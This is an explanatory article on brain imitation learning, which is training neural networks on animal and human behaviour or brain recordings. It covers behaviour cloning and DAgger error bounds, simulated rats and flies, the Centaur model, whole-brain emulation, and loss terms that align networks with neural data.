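# Brain imitation learning: training artificial agents on data from biological brains

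## What is brain imitation learning?

Brain imitation learning means training an artificial neural network to match the behaviour, recorded activity or emulated activity of a biological brain. An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple adjustable units, and most current AI systems are of this kind. They usually learn from things people have produced, such as text, photographs and labels. Brain imitation learning also uses data from the brain that did the writing or looking. For instance, a researcher might scan volunteers' brains while they look at photographs, then train an image-recognition network to treat two photographs as alike when the volunteers' brains responded to them similarly.

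The subject lies between machine learning and neuroscience and borrows its vocabulary from both.

### Agents, policies and teachers

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program playing a video game, a robot arm, or a mouse. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions. In an artificial agent, the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. To train the network, an engineer chooses a loss, a formula whose value is higher the further the network's output is from the desired one. A computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times. The training signal is the quantity that this procedure makes the network match or increase. Most disputes about brain imitation learning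 are about what a brain can usefully supply as that signal.

Imitation learning takes the signal from a demonstrator. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the engineer collects pairs of observations and actions from the demonstrator and trains the policy to predict the action from the observation. With $N$ such pairs, a common loss is

$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$

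where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action $a_i$ after observation $o_i$. The loss reaches zero only if the policy is certain, every time, of what the demonstrator did.

Distillation also has a teacher and a student, but the teacher is normally another network, and the student learns to reproduce its outputs or internal states. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, distinguishes distillation from imitation learning by what the learner receives. An imitation learner receives only the action the expert chose, such as "turn right", while a distilled student receives the teacher's probabilities for all the possible actions. If the teacher gives turning right a probability of 55 per cent and going straight on 45 per cent, the student can learn from that single example that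 the choice was close. A behaviour-cloning agent would have to watch many drivers at the same junction to learn this.

The forum post *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* ("ems" are emulated people) points out that in distillation, a student network can learn to match the teacher's intermediate activations as well as its outputs, provided that the engineer can read those activations and do calculations on them. Nobody has such access to a living brain, so the post proposes using data from brain implants instead. It also suggests a sensible preliminary test of whether distillation still works when the student sees an artificial teacher's internal state only through a noisy and much reduced projection, which is roughly what a brain recording is.

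### Neurons and the instruments that record them

Neurons, or nerve cells, communicate mainly by spikes, which are electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A neuron passes these signals on at synapses, the junctions where its activity makes another neuron more or less likely to spike. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience, and brains learn through these changes, which are called plasticity. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

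The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. Even a complete map of the connections between neurons, called a connectome, doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another in a living animal. Researchers need recordings of neural activity for that.

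Five recording methods come up repeatedly in this field. Most of the figures below are from Zanichelli and colleagues. The MEG figures come from *ABOT*, a paper on removing artefacts from neural recordings, and the spatial figure for electrode grids comes from *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of research with implanted electrodes in humans.

| Method | What it records | How finely in space | How finely in time |
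|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltage changes at the scalp | About a centimetre or worse, pooling millions of neurons | Milliseconds |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic fields from electric currents in neurons | A few millimetres | Under a millisecond |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Blood oxygen, which changes after neurons become active | Usually a few millimetres; a cubic millimetre still pools tens of thousands of neurons | About ten seconds |
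| Implanted electrodes | Voltage on or inside the brain | Several cubic millimetres for surface grids and depth electrodes; single neurons for microelectrodes | Milliseconds, enough to catch each spike |
| Calcium imaging | Light from an engineered protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron | Single neurons, up to about a million at once in mouse cortex | Typically 1 to 30 images a second, too slow to catch every spike |

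Recording methods that can resolve individual neurons cover very little of a human brain, while whole-brain methods combine the signals of many neurons. Calcium imaging comes closest to combining single-neuron resolution with whole-brain coverage, but it requires genetic modification and optical access to the brain, so researchers use it in animals and not in people.

### Emulation and simulation

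A more radical proposal is to rebuild the brain in software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described scanning a particular brain in detail and using the scan to build a model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In the now-standard sense, a whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the brain's outputs.

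Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a system have an internal state $x(t)$ that changes under inputs $I$ and produces outputs $O(t)$:

$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \quad O(t) = g(x(t))$

A second system, with its own update rule $F$ and output rule $G$, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if $F$ is also the same as $f$ after the states are relabelled one to one. For example, a table that lists a chess program's reply to every position would simulate the program, while the same program running on a different computer would emulate it.

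Taken literally, the definition is too strict for brains. Two copies of a chaotic system diverge if their starting states differ even slightly, and a circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard: the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The phrase "at a chosen level of detail" is a more serious difficulty, because it requires a scale at which a modeller can ignore everything finer without getting the larger behaviour wrong. That scale is perhaps spikes and synapses, or perhaps the chemistry inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation and accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

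Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They argue that the model fails because a diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain. By the same reasoning, Max Schons, who led the project, describes large language models as "brain simulators" in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The argument loses some force when the record of behaviour is longer and more varied than a diary.

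Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the target brain's neurons. The later summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* sets a stricter threshold for recordings, which must capture more than 95 per cent of neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume simultaneously. Neither threshold measures accuracy. A model could include every neuron and still predict the animal badly, so the 2025 report treats faithfulness as a separate quantity to measure.

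### Where the idea came from

Around 2017, the Reddit user starspawn0 wrote a post titled "A possible unexpected path to strong AI (AGI)", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Gwern (2018) credited the post with identifying a new line of research and made a longer case for it in the essay *WBE and DRL* (whole-brain emulation and deep reinforcement learning). Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by trial, error and reward.

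Brain recordings can be useful for training a network even when they are far too incomplete to serve as a blueprint for a brain. Gwern called it "a false dichotomy" to assume, as people discussing artificial brains tended to, that engineers would either train a network from scratch, with at most a loose inspiration from biology, or scan one person's brain more or less neuron by neuron and run the result. A recording only has to contain something that would otherwise be hard for the network to learn. For example, where a driver looks shows which parts of the scene matter, and an EEG taken while someone listens to music can serve as an extra description of the music. fMRI could be used to push a network towards activation patterns like those of a human looking at the same picture, in the hope that the network also gains some of the human ability to generalise from a few examples.

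Gwern therefore predicted that a network that imitates brains, without copying any particular one, might reach general intelligence long before an emulation does. Emulation has to wait until somebody can scan an entire brain and afford to run it, while imitation can start with whatever data exists and improve as instruments improve. The prediction leaves open whether imitation would beat training from scratch.

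The goal also differed from that of emulation. Gwern treated each brain as one sample from a population whose members all run some version of the same general algorithm, and wanted to capture that algorithm rather than reproduce one person. The essay sketches a meta-learning scheme in which a single starting network learns to adapt quickly to anyone's recordings. Sandberg and Bostrom had similarly distinguished a "species generic" emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, from an "individual" emulation, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Gwern's proposal resembles the species-generic kind but is less demanding, since it doesn't require the network's internal causes to match the brain's.

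The essay acknowledges the obvious objection that a network could learn the same things more easily from more ordinary data. Gwern suspected that this was usually true, wrote that the methods were not necessarily the best for any task, and did not advise readers to rush to use them. In 2018, it seemed notable that the prototypes worked at all. Gwern would have said beforehand that of course EEG could not improve a music or image classifier.

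Eight years later the idea still has followers. Gwern's running bibliography, the *‘brain imitation learning’ directory*, has entries dated 2026. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) argues for training large general-purpose models on human brain data, and describes the approach as largely unexplored for high-level cognition. The suspicion about ordinary data has held up well, though, since today's language models became as capable as they are without brain data. Donoso therefore proposes using brain recordings to supplement text and images, only at the training steps where they might add most.

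### Three sources of signal

Donoso's notation helps sort the possible training signals. Let $B(t)$ be everything a person's brain does over time, $A(t)$ the person's observable actions, and $B^*(t)$ whatever the instruments record. Actions are a projection of brain activity, because many internal processes could end in the same spoken word. Recordings approximate brain activity and may include parts of it that never show up in action. A full emulation, which Donoso's scheme does not cover, would supply $B(t)$ itself, at the level of detail its builders gave it.

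Behaviour is the least informative of these sources but by far the most plentiful. It includes text, speech, keystrokes, steering and ratings. Eye movements also count as behaviour because, like hand movements, they are an output of the brain, although Gwern groups eye tracking with brain signals.

Partial recordings come next. For example, Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, used recordings from the motor cortex of macaques to train networks that control a simulated arm. They trained the networks so that their internal states would be organised similarly to the recorded brain activity. The networks need the recordings only during training.

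A full brain emulation would be the richest source of training data. Researchers could give it any input, stop it, rewind it and read every variable in it, as they normally can when distilling one artificial network into another.

Richer data are not always more useful. Speech carries limited information, but a transcript preserves every word, whereas more than 20 spoken words can influence a single fMRI image, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. The transcript is therefore clearly better for training a network to predict the next word. Brain recordings can be worth their cost only if they contain information that is missing from behaviour and that the instrument's blurring has not destroyed.

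For mammals, the only data available today are behaviour and partial recordings. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and scattered light keeps microscopes from resolving single cells deeper than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest dense wiring map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole, and the largest human sample is of similar size, about a millionth of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no organism in which researchers had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once, spike by spike. Research on fruit flies is further along, with complete connectomes and working models built on them. Supercomputers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but the models' builders had to estimate the wiring from coarse brain scans, and under the definitions above these models are simulations.

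## How far can an agent get by copying behaviour alone?

Behaviour is easy to collect, so recording a brain only makes sense if copying behaviour falls short somewhere. It can do so in at least two ways. A copied policy can drift into situations that its demonstrator never met, and it can produce the right behaviour by the wrong mechanism. Researchers have a good theory of drift and some effective remedies for it. Whether the mechanism matters depends on what the copy is for.

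### How small errors grow

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the situations that the demonstrator got into. Once the policy runs by itself, its own actions determine what it sees next. Write $d_{\pi^*}$ for the distribution of situations that the expert's policy $\pi^*$ meets, $d_\pi$ for those that the learner's policy $\pi$ meets, and $\ell(s,\pi)$ for the learner's error in situation $s$. Behaviour cloning minimises

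$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$

but the learner's performance depends on

$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$

The mismatch is a case of distribution shift, the difference between the situations a model trained on and those it later encounters. For instance, a careful driver provides thousands of examples of staying in the middle of the lane and almost none of steering back from the verge.

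If a learner has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. It makes only one error on average over those 100 steps, which need not be serious. The problem becomes serious if the first error puts the agent somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a task last $T$ steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. If the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations, then

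$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because the learner has up to $T$ opportunities to leave the expert's path, each with an average probability of about $\epsilon$, and each departure can spoil up to $T$ steps. For a 100-step task with a 1 per cent error rate, $T^2\epsilon$ is 100, which is the maximum possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. An error rate of 0.1 per cent lowers the bound to 10, but doubling the length of the task then raises it to 40.

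This is a worst case, but it does occur on some tasks, where a cloned policy's total loss grows with the square of the task's length.

### Asking the expert again

The natural remedy is to show the expert the learner's mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a simple way to do this, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The engineer first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations, as in behaviour cloning. The policy then runs, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The engineer adds these labelled situations to the dataset, trains a new policy on the whole dataset, and repeats.

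If the resulting policy has an error rate of $\epsilon$ in its own situations, the bound becomes

$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. When a single error is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger can teach a driver to return from the verge but not from the bottom of a ravine.

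Ross and colleagues tried the method on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human player supplied the correct steering, and a very simple controller learned to steer from a 25-by-19-pixel image. With plain cloning, more laps from the human didn't reduce the number of falls. The laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of relabelling and never fell after fifteen.

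Their experiment with Super Mario Bros. shows the same problem. The expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The agent trained to copy it had no examples of standing right up against an obstacle, so it often got stuck there.

DAgger helped much less when the learner's output had little effect on its next input. In a test of reading handwritten words letter by letter, where the previous letter served as a clue to the next, plain cloning got 83.6 per cent of letters right and Ross and colleagues raised this to 85.5 per cent with DAgger. A wrong letter gave the learner one misleading clue, but it could still use the image of the next letter.

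The quadratic bound can also be too pessimistic about plain cloning. It takes the error rate per step as given, whereas an engineer usually has a certain number of complete demonstrations. Suppose there are $n$ of them, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's. Suppose also that the learner finds a policy that agrees with the expert throughout all $n$ demonstrations. A policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in a fraction $\delta$ of runs passes that test with probability $(1-\delta)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\delta n}$. Adding up this risk over all the policies in the set shows that, with probability at least $1-p$, the chosen policy has

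$\delta \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/p)}{n}$

In all other runs, the learner does exactly what the expert would have done and never reaches an unfamiliar situation. Its performance therefore falls short of the expert's by at most $T\ln(|\Pi|/p)/n$. This bound grows linearly with the task's length $T$ rather than quadratically, and requires no relabelling. If only a run's success or failure counts, the bound doesn't depend on $T$.

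The most doubtful assumption is that the set includes the expert's policy. The kart's controller, a weighted sum of pixel colours, almost certainly couldn't reproduce a human's steering, which may be another reason extra laps didn't help. The assumption is also doubtful for brains in general, because what a person or a rat does next depends on memory, hunger and attention as well as on what a camera can see. The same observation can therefore lead to different actions. More demonstrations can teach a policy how often each action follows an observation, but not which action will follow in a given case.

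Relabelling also requires an expert who can show what they would have done in the agent's position. A person with a joystick can do this, slowly. Researchers can't ask a real rat what it would have done in a simulated rat's position, but they could query an emulated rat, if one existed, as often as they liked.

### Rats and flies in a physics simulator

Video recordings of animals also lack the actions that behaviour cloning learns to predict, because a camera shows how a rat moved but not the commands that its brain sent to its muscles. Researchers get round this by building a simulated body and using reinforcement learning to train a network to control it, rewarding the network when the body moves as the animal did. The network practises from whatever poses it reaches, so it also learns to recover from its own mistakes. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of models of movement, lists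 rats, mice and flies among the animals modelled this way.

In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind published work on a virtual rodent controlled by a neural network (Neuroscience News, *Virtual Rat with AI Brain Mimics Real Rodent Movement*). The network receives a movement recorded from a real rat and must produce the forces that would make the simulated body perform it. Neuroscientists call a system that works backwards from movement to forces an inverse dynamics model, and many think brains contain such models. The network could imitate some behaviours it had not trained on.

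The researchers then compared activity inside the network with recordings from the brains of real rats making the same movements. The recordings came from the motor cortex and the sensorimotor striatum, a deeper region that helps control movement. The network's activity predicted the neurons' activity better than any feature of the rats' movements did.

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) have since corrected the numbers behind this result in *Author Correction*, because a software bug had caused them to exclude many usable neurons. The corrected analysis lists 1,788 of 2,654 probable single neurons from the striatum (about 67 per cent) and 1,095 of 1,177 from the motor cortex (about 93 per cent) as predicted. The conclusions stayed the same.

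This result is striking because the network's internal activity resembled a rat's in some respects, even though its training used only movements and a rat-like body, with no neural data. But the network was compared with features of movement as a predictor of neural activity, and a quite different controller that computed the same forces might have predicted that activity equally well. The result supports the idea that these regions compute something like inverse dynamics, but it doesn't show that they do so with the same circuitry as the network.

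In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how long a similar imitation lasts. Their simulated rat has 67 joint angles and 38 motors, and they had 842 five-second training clips of real rats walking, rearing and grooming. On new clips, the tracked points on the body were typically about 7 millimetres from their targets, less than 5 per cent of an adult rat's length. The network needed only about 100 training clips, or eight minutes of behaviour, to perform nearly as well on new clips as on the training clips.

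The researchers then let the network follow full three-hour recordings, ending a run whenever the body strayed too far from the real rat's pose. About 83 per cent of runs lasted at least two minutes, which is 24 times the length of a five-second training clip. If failures come at a steady rate, the chance of failing in any five seconds is about 0.8 per cent. Errors still built up slowly when the network didn't fully recover, and some runs eventually failed.

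Following a recording is an easier job than being a rat, of course. The network sees the real rat's upcoming poses all the way through, so it has to work out how to make each movement but never which movement to make. To find out what the skill was worth without a rat to follow, Zhang and colleagues froze the part of the network that turns intended movements into forces and trained a new network to steer it. On one task, escaping from a bowl of uneven ground, the combination succeeded where a network trained from scratch failed. (With simpler motors the network trained from scratch escaped too, but it moved unnaturally.)

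On another task, running at a set speed, the imitator reached only about 0.6 metres per second, which was about two standard deviations above the average speed in its training data. The network trained from scratch reached 2 metres per second, but with a jittery gait unlike a rat's. Copying real rats had given the imitator a useful repertoire of movements but made it hard to go beyond them.

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, applied the same approach to a fruit fly. They built a simulated body from microscope images of a female fly, with 67 segments and 102 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. The controllers are ordinary neural networks, unlike the fly models that other groups have built from the wiring of a real fly's brain.

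The flight controller learned from 216 trajectories, about 43 seconds of flying. On 56 new trajectories, its median error was 0.25 millimetres in position and less than 5 degrees in orientation. The walking controller, which had about 64 minutes of data, reproduced the way real flies coordinate their legs and keep more of them on the ground at lower speeds. The paper's reported median position error for walking is 0.4 centimetres, more than the fly's body length (0.297 centimetres). That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results and may be a misprint.

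Like the rat's controller, the fly's controller follows commands. At every step, it receives a steering command that specifies how the body's position and orientation should change. The researchers reused the flight controller for tasks that need vision by training a second network to issue these commands based on visual input from the terrain. With this network, the fly flew through a winding trench without hitting the walls. But the second network learned by trial and error, not by copying flies.

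### Centaur and language models

People's actions are often recorded, such as which button a participant presses in a psychology experiment, so behaviour cloning applies directly. Binz and colleagues (2024) used it to train *Centaur*, which is listed in Gwern's *‘brain imitation learning’ directory*. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has done so far. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants it had not seen in training better than the specialised models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks.

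When a model predicts a person's next choice from their real previous choices, its earlier mistakes don't carry over. Simulating a participant is harder, because each choice then depends on the model's own earlier ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova et al., 2025) found that Centaur's behaviour systematically diverged from people's in such simulations, even though its predictions were accurate. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur generate its own choices on a few tasks and found its behaviour broadly human-like, so the result may depend on the task and on how closely the behaviour is examined.

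Other critics accept Centaur's predictions but deny that they make it a model of the mind. *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2026) replaced the task instructions with an order to choose option A, and found that the model still tended to give the answers that suited the original task.

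These are serious objections to using Centaur in place of human volunteers, particularly in a new experiment, where nobody would know which of its answers to distrust. They matter less for another use Binz and colleagues made of it, which requires only good predictions. When Centaur correctly predicts choices that a simple, understandable theory gets wrong, psychologists know there is some regularity left to explain and can improve the theory.

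Language models are by far the largest case of copying human behaviour. In the first stage of training, a model is given text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The text so far is the observation and the token the writer chose is the action, so the loss is the behaviour-cloning loss, with millions of writers as the demonstrators. From text alone, the models learned grammar and many facts, and they learned to write programs and follow many kinds of argument.

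Imitation explains only part of what language models can do. After the imitation stage, developers train them by reinforcement learning, using people's ratings or tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model then has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier output, and it can become better at a task than the people it copied. Human text may also be unusually good material for cloning. People correct themselves, debug their programs and argue with one another in writing, so the demonstrations contain many of the recoveries that were missing from the kart's laps.

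### How much does behaviour reveal about the brain behind it?

None of this refutes the diary argument from Zanichelli and colleagues, which rests on how little information behaviour carries. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One of their examples is a fast typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text carries only about one bit per character, because the preceding letters make most characters easy to guess, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second.

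At 10 bits per second, 30 years of waking life comes to about 6 billion bits, which would fit in a gigabyte. The brain has 100 trillion or more synapses, so even a complete record of those 30 years would provide only about one bit for every 16,000 synapses, and a diary would provide far less. No training method could work out the strength of each synapse from either record.

But a copy may not need the strength of each synapse. Many different combinations of strengths would presumably produce the same behaviour, just as two networks with different parameters can both recognise cats. People also have a lot in common, so a model can learn most of what it needs from other people's writing and use the diary only for what is unique to its author. The diary argument is therefore a much stronger objection to copying one person than to copying human abilities in general. For example, no amount of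 other people's writing will supply a childhood memory that the diary never mentions.

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which is a separate problem that more data might not solve. Physiologists call one version of this Bernstein's degrees-of-freedom problem, in which many combinations of muscle forces result in the same movement. A person can hold an arm in one position with the muscles fairly relaxed or with opposing muscles straining against each other, and the two would look almost the same on video. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers may not send the same commands as a real rat's brain. They narrow the possibilities by penalising wasted energy and using a realistic body, and suggest that measuring muscle activity or forces on the ground would narrow them further.

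The simulated fly provides a small test of whether an agent that copies an animal's movement also learns to produce it in the same way. During flight training, Vaxenburg and colleagues rewarded the controller for matching the path and orientation of a real fly's body, and kept the recorded wing angles for checking afterwards. The model's wing strokes were similar to a real fly's, and it made sharp turns in the same way, through slight differences between the left and right wings. Some of the similarity was there from the start, because the controller works by adjusting a wing-beat pattern taken from real flies. The model followed nearly the same path as the real flies but varied its wing-beat frequency less during manoeuvres, by at most about 10 beats per second compared with up to 40 in real flies.

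The difference in technique would hardly matter for a flying robot. It would also hardly matter for a program that completes sentences or writes code, provided that its users test it on the kind of work they will give it, because they can then judge it by its results.

The mechanism matters to a scientist who wants to know what a drug or an injury would do to the animal. Two controllers that move a healthy rat's body identically may fail in different ways after losing a tenth of their units, and recordings of healthy behaviour give no reason to prefer one to the other. The mechanism also matters when an agent has to act in circumstances unlike any in its training data, because what it does there depends on how it produced the familiar behaviour. Brain recordings might help in both cases if they reveal differences between mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

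## How is brain activity turned into a training signal?

The usual way to train a network on brain recordings is to add a second term to the loss:

$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{brain}}$

The task loss measures how badly the network does its task, such as labelling photographs. The brain loss measures how much the network's internal activity differs from the recorded brain activity, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the brain loss gets. If $\alpha$ is zero, the network trains on the task loss alone. If $\alpha$ is too large, the network's activity becomes more like the brain's, but the network does its task worse.

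The two terms don't need the same data. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories, but their brain loss used data from mice that had looked at 5,000 other pictures, so the mice didn't have to see the whole training set. At each step, the network processed a batch of labelled photographs and then a batch of picture pairs that the mice had seen, and both losses adjusted the same parameters.

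The two losses can also conflict. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) studied a way to detect this for added losses in general in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*. Each loss has a gradient, which gives the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, a small gradient step to lower the brain loss also lowers the task loss. If they point in opposite directions, the engineer can leave out the brain loss for that step.

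### Predicting the recording

The most direct brain loss comes from regression, in which the network's internal activity has to predict the recording:

$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{NV}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\left(r_{iv} - w_v\cdot h_\theta(x_i)\right)^2$

Here $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's internal activity for stimulus $x_i$, and $r_{iv}$ is the recorded response of neuron or voxel $v$ to the same stimulus. (A voxel is one of the small blocks that make up an fMRI image.) Training also adjusts the weights $w_v$, which convert the network's activity into a predicted response for $v$.

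In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used this loss to train speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. They averaged a model's activity over each stretch of audio and added a layer that predicted tens of thousands of voxels from the average. They then used the prediction error to adjust both the new layer and most of the model beneath it. They used no task loss at this stage because the models had already learned from hundreds of hours of speech or more.

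Li and colleagues chose not to use regression because the translating weights can fit the neural data without the network itself changing much. Suppose one unit in a network responds to dogs and 99 respond to grass, while the recorded neurons respond only to dogs. The weights can pick out the dog unit and predict the neurons perfectly, so the other 99 units never have to change.

### Matching what the brain treats as alike

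Their alternative was to match representational similarity, which compares two systems by which stimuli each treats as alike. Let $r_i$ be the list of all recorded responses to stimulus $i$, and $\bar r$ the average list over all stimuli. The similarity of two stimuli is

$S_{ij} = \frac{(r_i-\bar r)\cdot(r_j-\bar r)}{\lVert r_i-\bar r\rVert\,\lVert r_j-\bar r\rVert}$

It is 1 if the two stimuli move the neurons away from their average in exactly the same way, and -1 if they do so in opposite ways. The same formula works for the units of a network, and the loss for a pair of stimuli is

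$L_{\text{sim}} = \left[\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{net}}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{brain}})\right]^2$

The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so a gap between 0.90 and 0.95 counts for more than one between 0.10 and 0.15.

Given photographs of a dog on grass, a dog on a sofa and an empty lawn, a brain might respond similarly to the two dog pictures, while a network might group the two pictures with grass because of their background.

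| Pair | Brain similarity | Network similarity | Loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass, dog on sofa | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | Moves them together |
| Dog on grass, empty lawn | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.59 | Moves them apart |
| Dog on sofa, empty lawn | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | None |

The penalty changes how the network groups the pictures but doesn't specify what any of them shows. That information has to come from the labels in the task loss. All of the network's units count towards its similarities, so the 99 grass units have to change.

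This method also avoids the need to match individual units to neurons, because it represents each system as a table comparing stimuli with one another. The engineer still has to choose which layer of the network to compare. Li and colleagues made the choice among five layers part of training, which usually selected a single layer near the input.

Kapitonova and Ball used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of network units and a weighted sum of brain signals that correlate as strongly as possible, then a second such pair, and so on. They averaged 12 of these correlations, multiplied the average by $\alpha$, and subtracted the result from the task loss. This is a looser kind of match because the network only has to share some of the main patterns in the brain signals, not reproduce all the distances between brain states.

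### Pairing brain states with network states

In contrastive alignment, the computer takes a batch of stimuli and compares every brain state with every network state. Training raises the similarity of pairs that belong to the same stimulus relative to the others. For stimulus $i$, Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain2Model Transfer*, used the loss

$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(S_{ii})}{\sum_j \exp(S_{ij})}$

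where $S_{ij}$ is now the scaled similarity between the brain's state for stimulus $i$ and the network's state for stimulus $j$. With four stimuli and no difference between right and wrong pairs, the loss is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the right pair scores 3 points higher than each of the others, the loss falls to about 0.14.

The person and the network must receive the same stimuli, which is hard to arrange when an agent's own choices determine what it sees next. For a driving task, Aquino and colleagues therefore trained a network on images from one simulator and separately showed it the scenes that volunteers had seen in another. They penalised the squared difference between 64 values inside the network and the volunteers' 64 EEG channels only on the volunteers' scenes. Five of the 110 training runs became unstable, perhaps because the two sets of scenes differed too much.

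### Weights, rewards and scores

Brain data can also influence training without giving the network any internal activity to copy. Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2018), in *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, used it to decide how much each training example should count. They first trained a program to tell from one volunteer's fMRI responses whether a photograph showed, for example, an animal. The program's estimated probability became a weight $c$ for that photograph. They then trained a second classifier, which saw only the photographs, with the loss

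$\max\left(0,\ (1-z)(1+c)\right)$

where $z$ is positive if the classifier is right and larger if it is more confident. An example with $z=0.4$ costs 0.6 if $c$ is zero and 1.14 if $c$ is 0.9. Photographs without a recording simply get a weight of zero.

The weights were probabilities that a photograph showed an animal, so animal pictures would generally have counted for more than the rest. Some of the benefit may have come from that imbalance, which can be created without brain scans. Giving every animal picture the same extra weight would test this.

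A brain response can also serve as a reward. For instance, a person's EEG changes when they watch a robot make a mistake, and a decoder can turn that change into a penalty for reinforcement learning. Gwern suggested in *WBE and DRL* that brain-based rewards would be most useful for things people find hard to label, such as moral judgements or feelings of safety.

Finally, resemblance to a brain can help choose a network's architecture, meaning the number, type and arrangement of its layers. To identify promising designs before training them fully, Bashivan, Tensen and DiCarlo (2018), in *Teacher Guided Architecture Search*, trained each candidate briefly and scored it by its accuracy plus $\alpha$ times its similarity to a teacher. When the teacher was an artificial network, similarity helped most in the first few passes through the training data, after which accuracy alone was the better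 guide. When the teacher was a set of recordings from 296 sites in the visual cortex of two macaques, the search found a network with an error rate of 32.5 per cent, compared with 34.4 per cent for a search guided by accuracy alone. Blanchard (2018), in *A Neurobiological Evaluation Metric for Neural Network Model Search*, proposed a similar score based on human fMRI.

### Why the finished network needs no recordings

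All of these methods except rewards use the recording in the loss, the example weights or the search score, but never in the network's input. The trained network can therefore label a photograph without a brain scan. By contrast, an agent that learns from a reward decoded from the brain needs a person wearing electrodes for as long as that learning continues.

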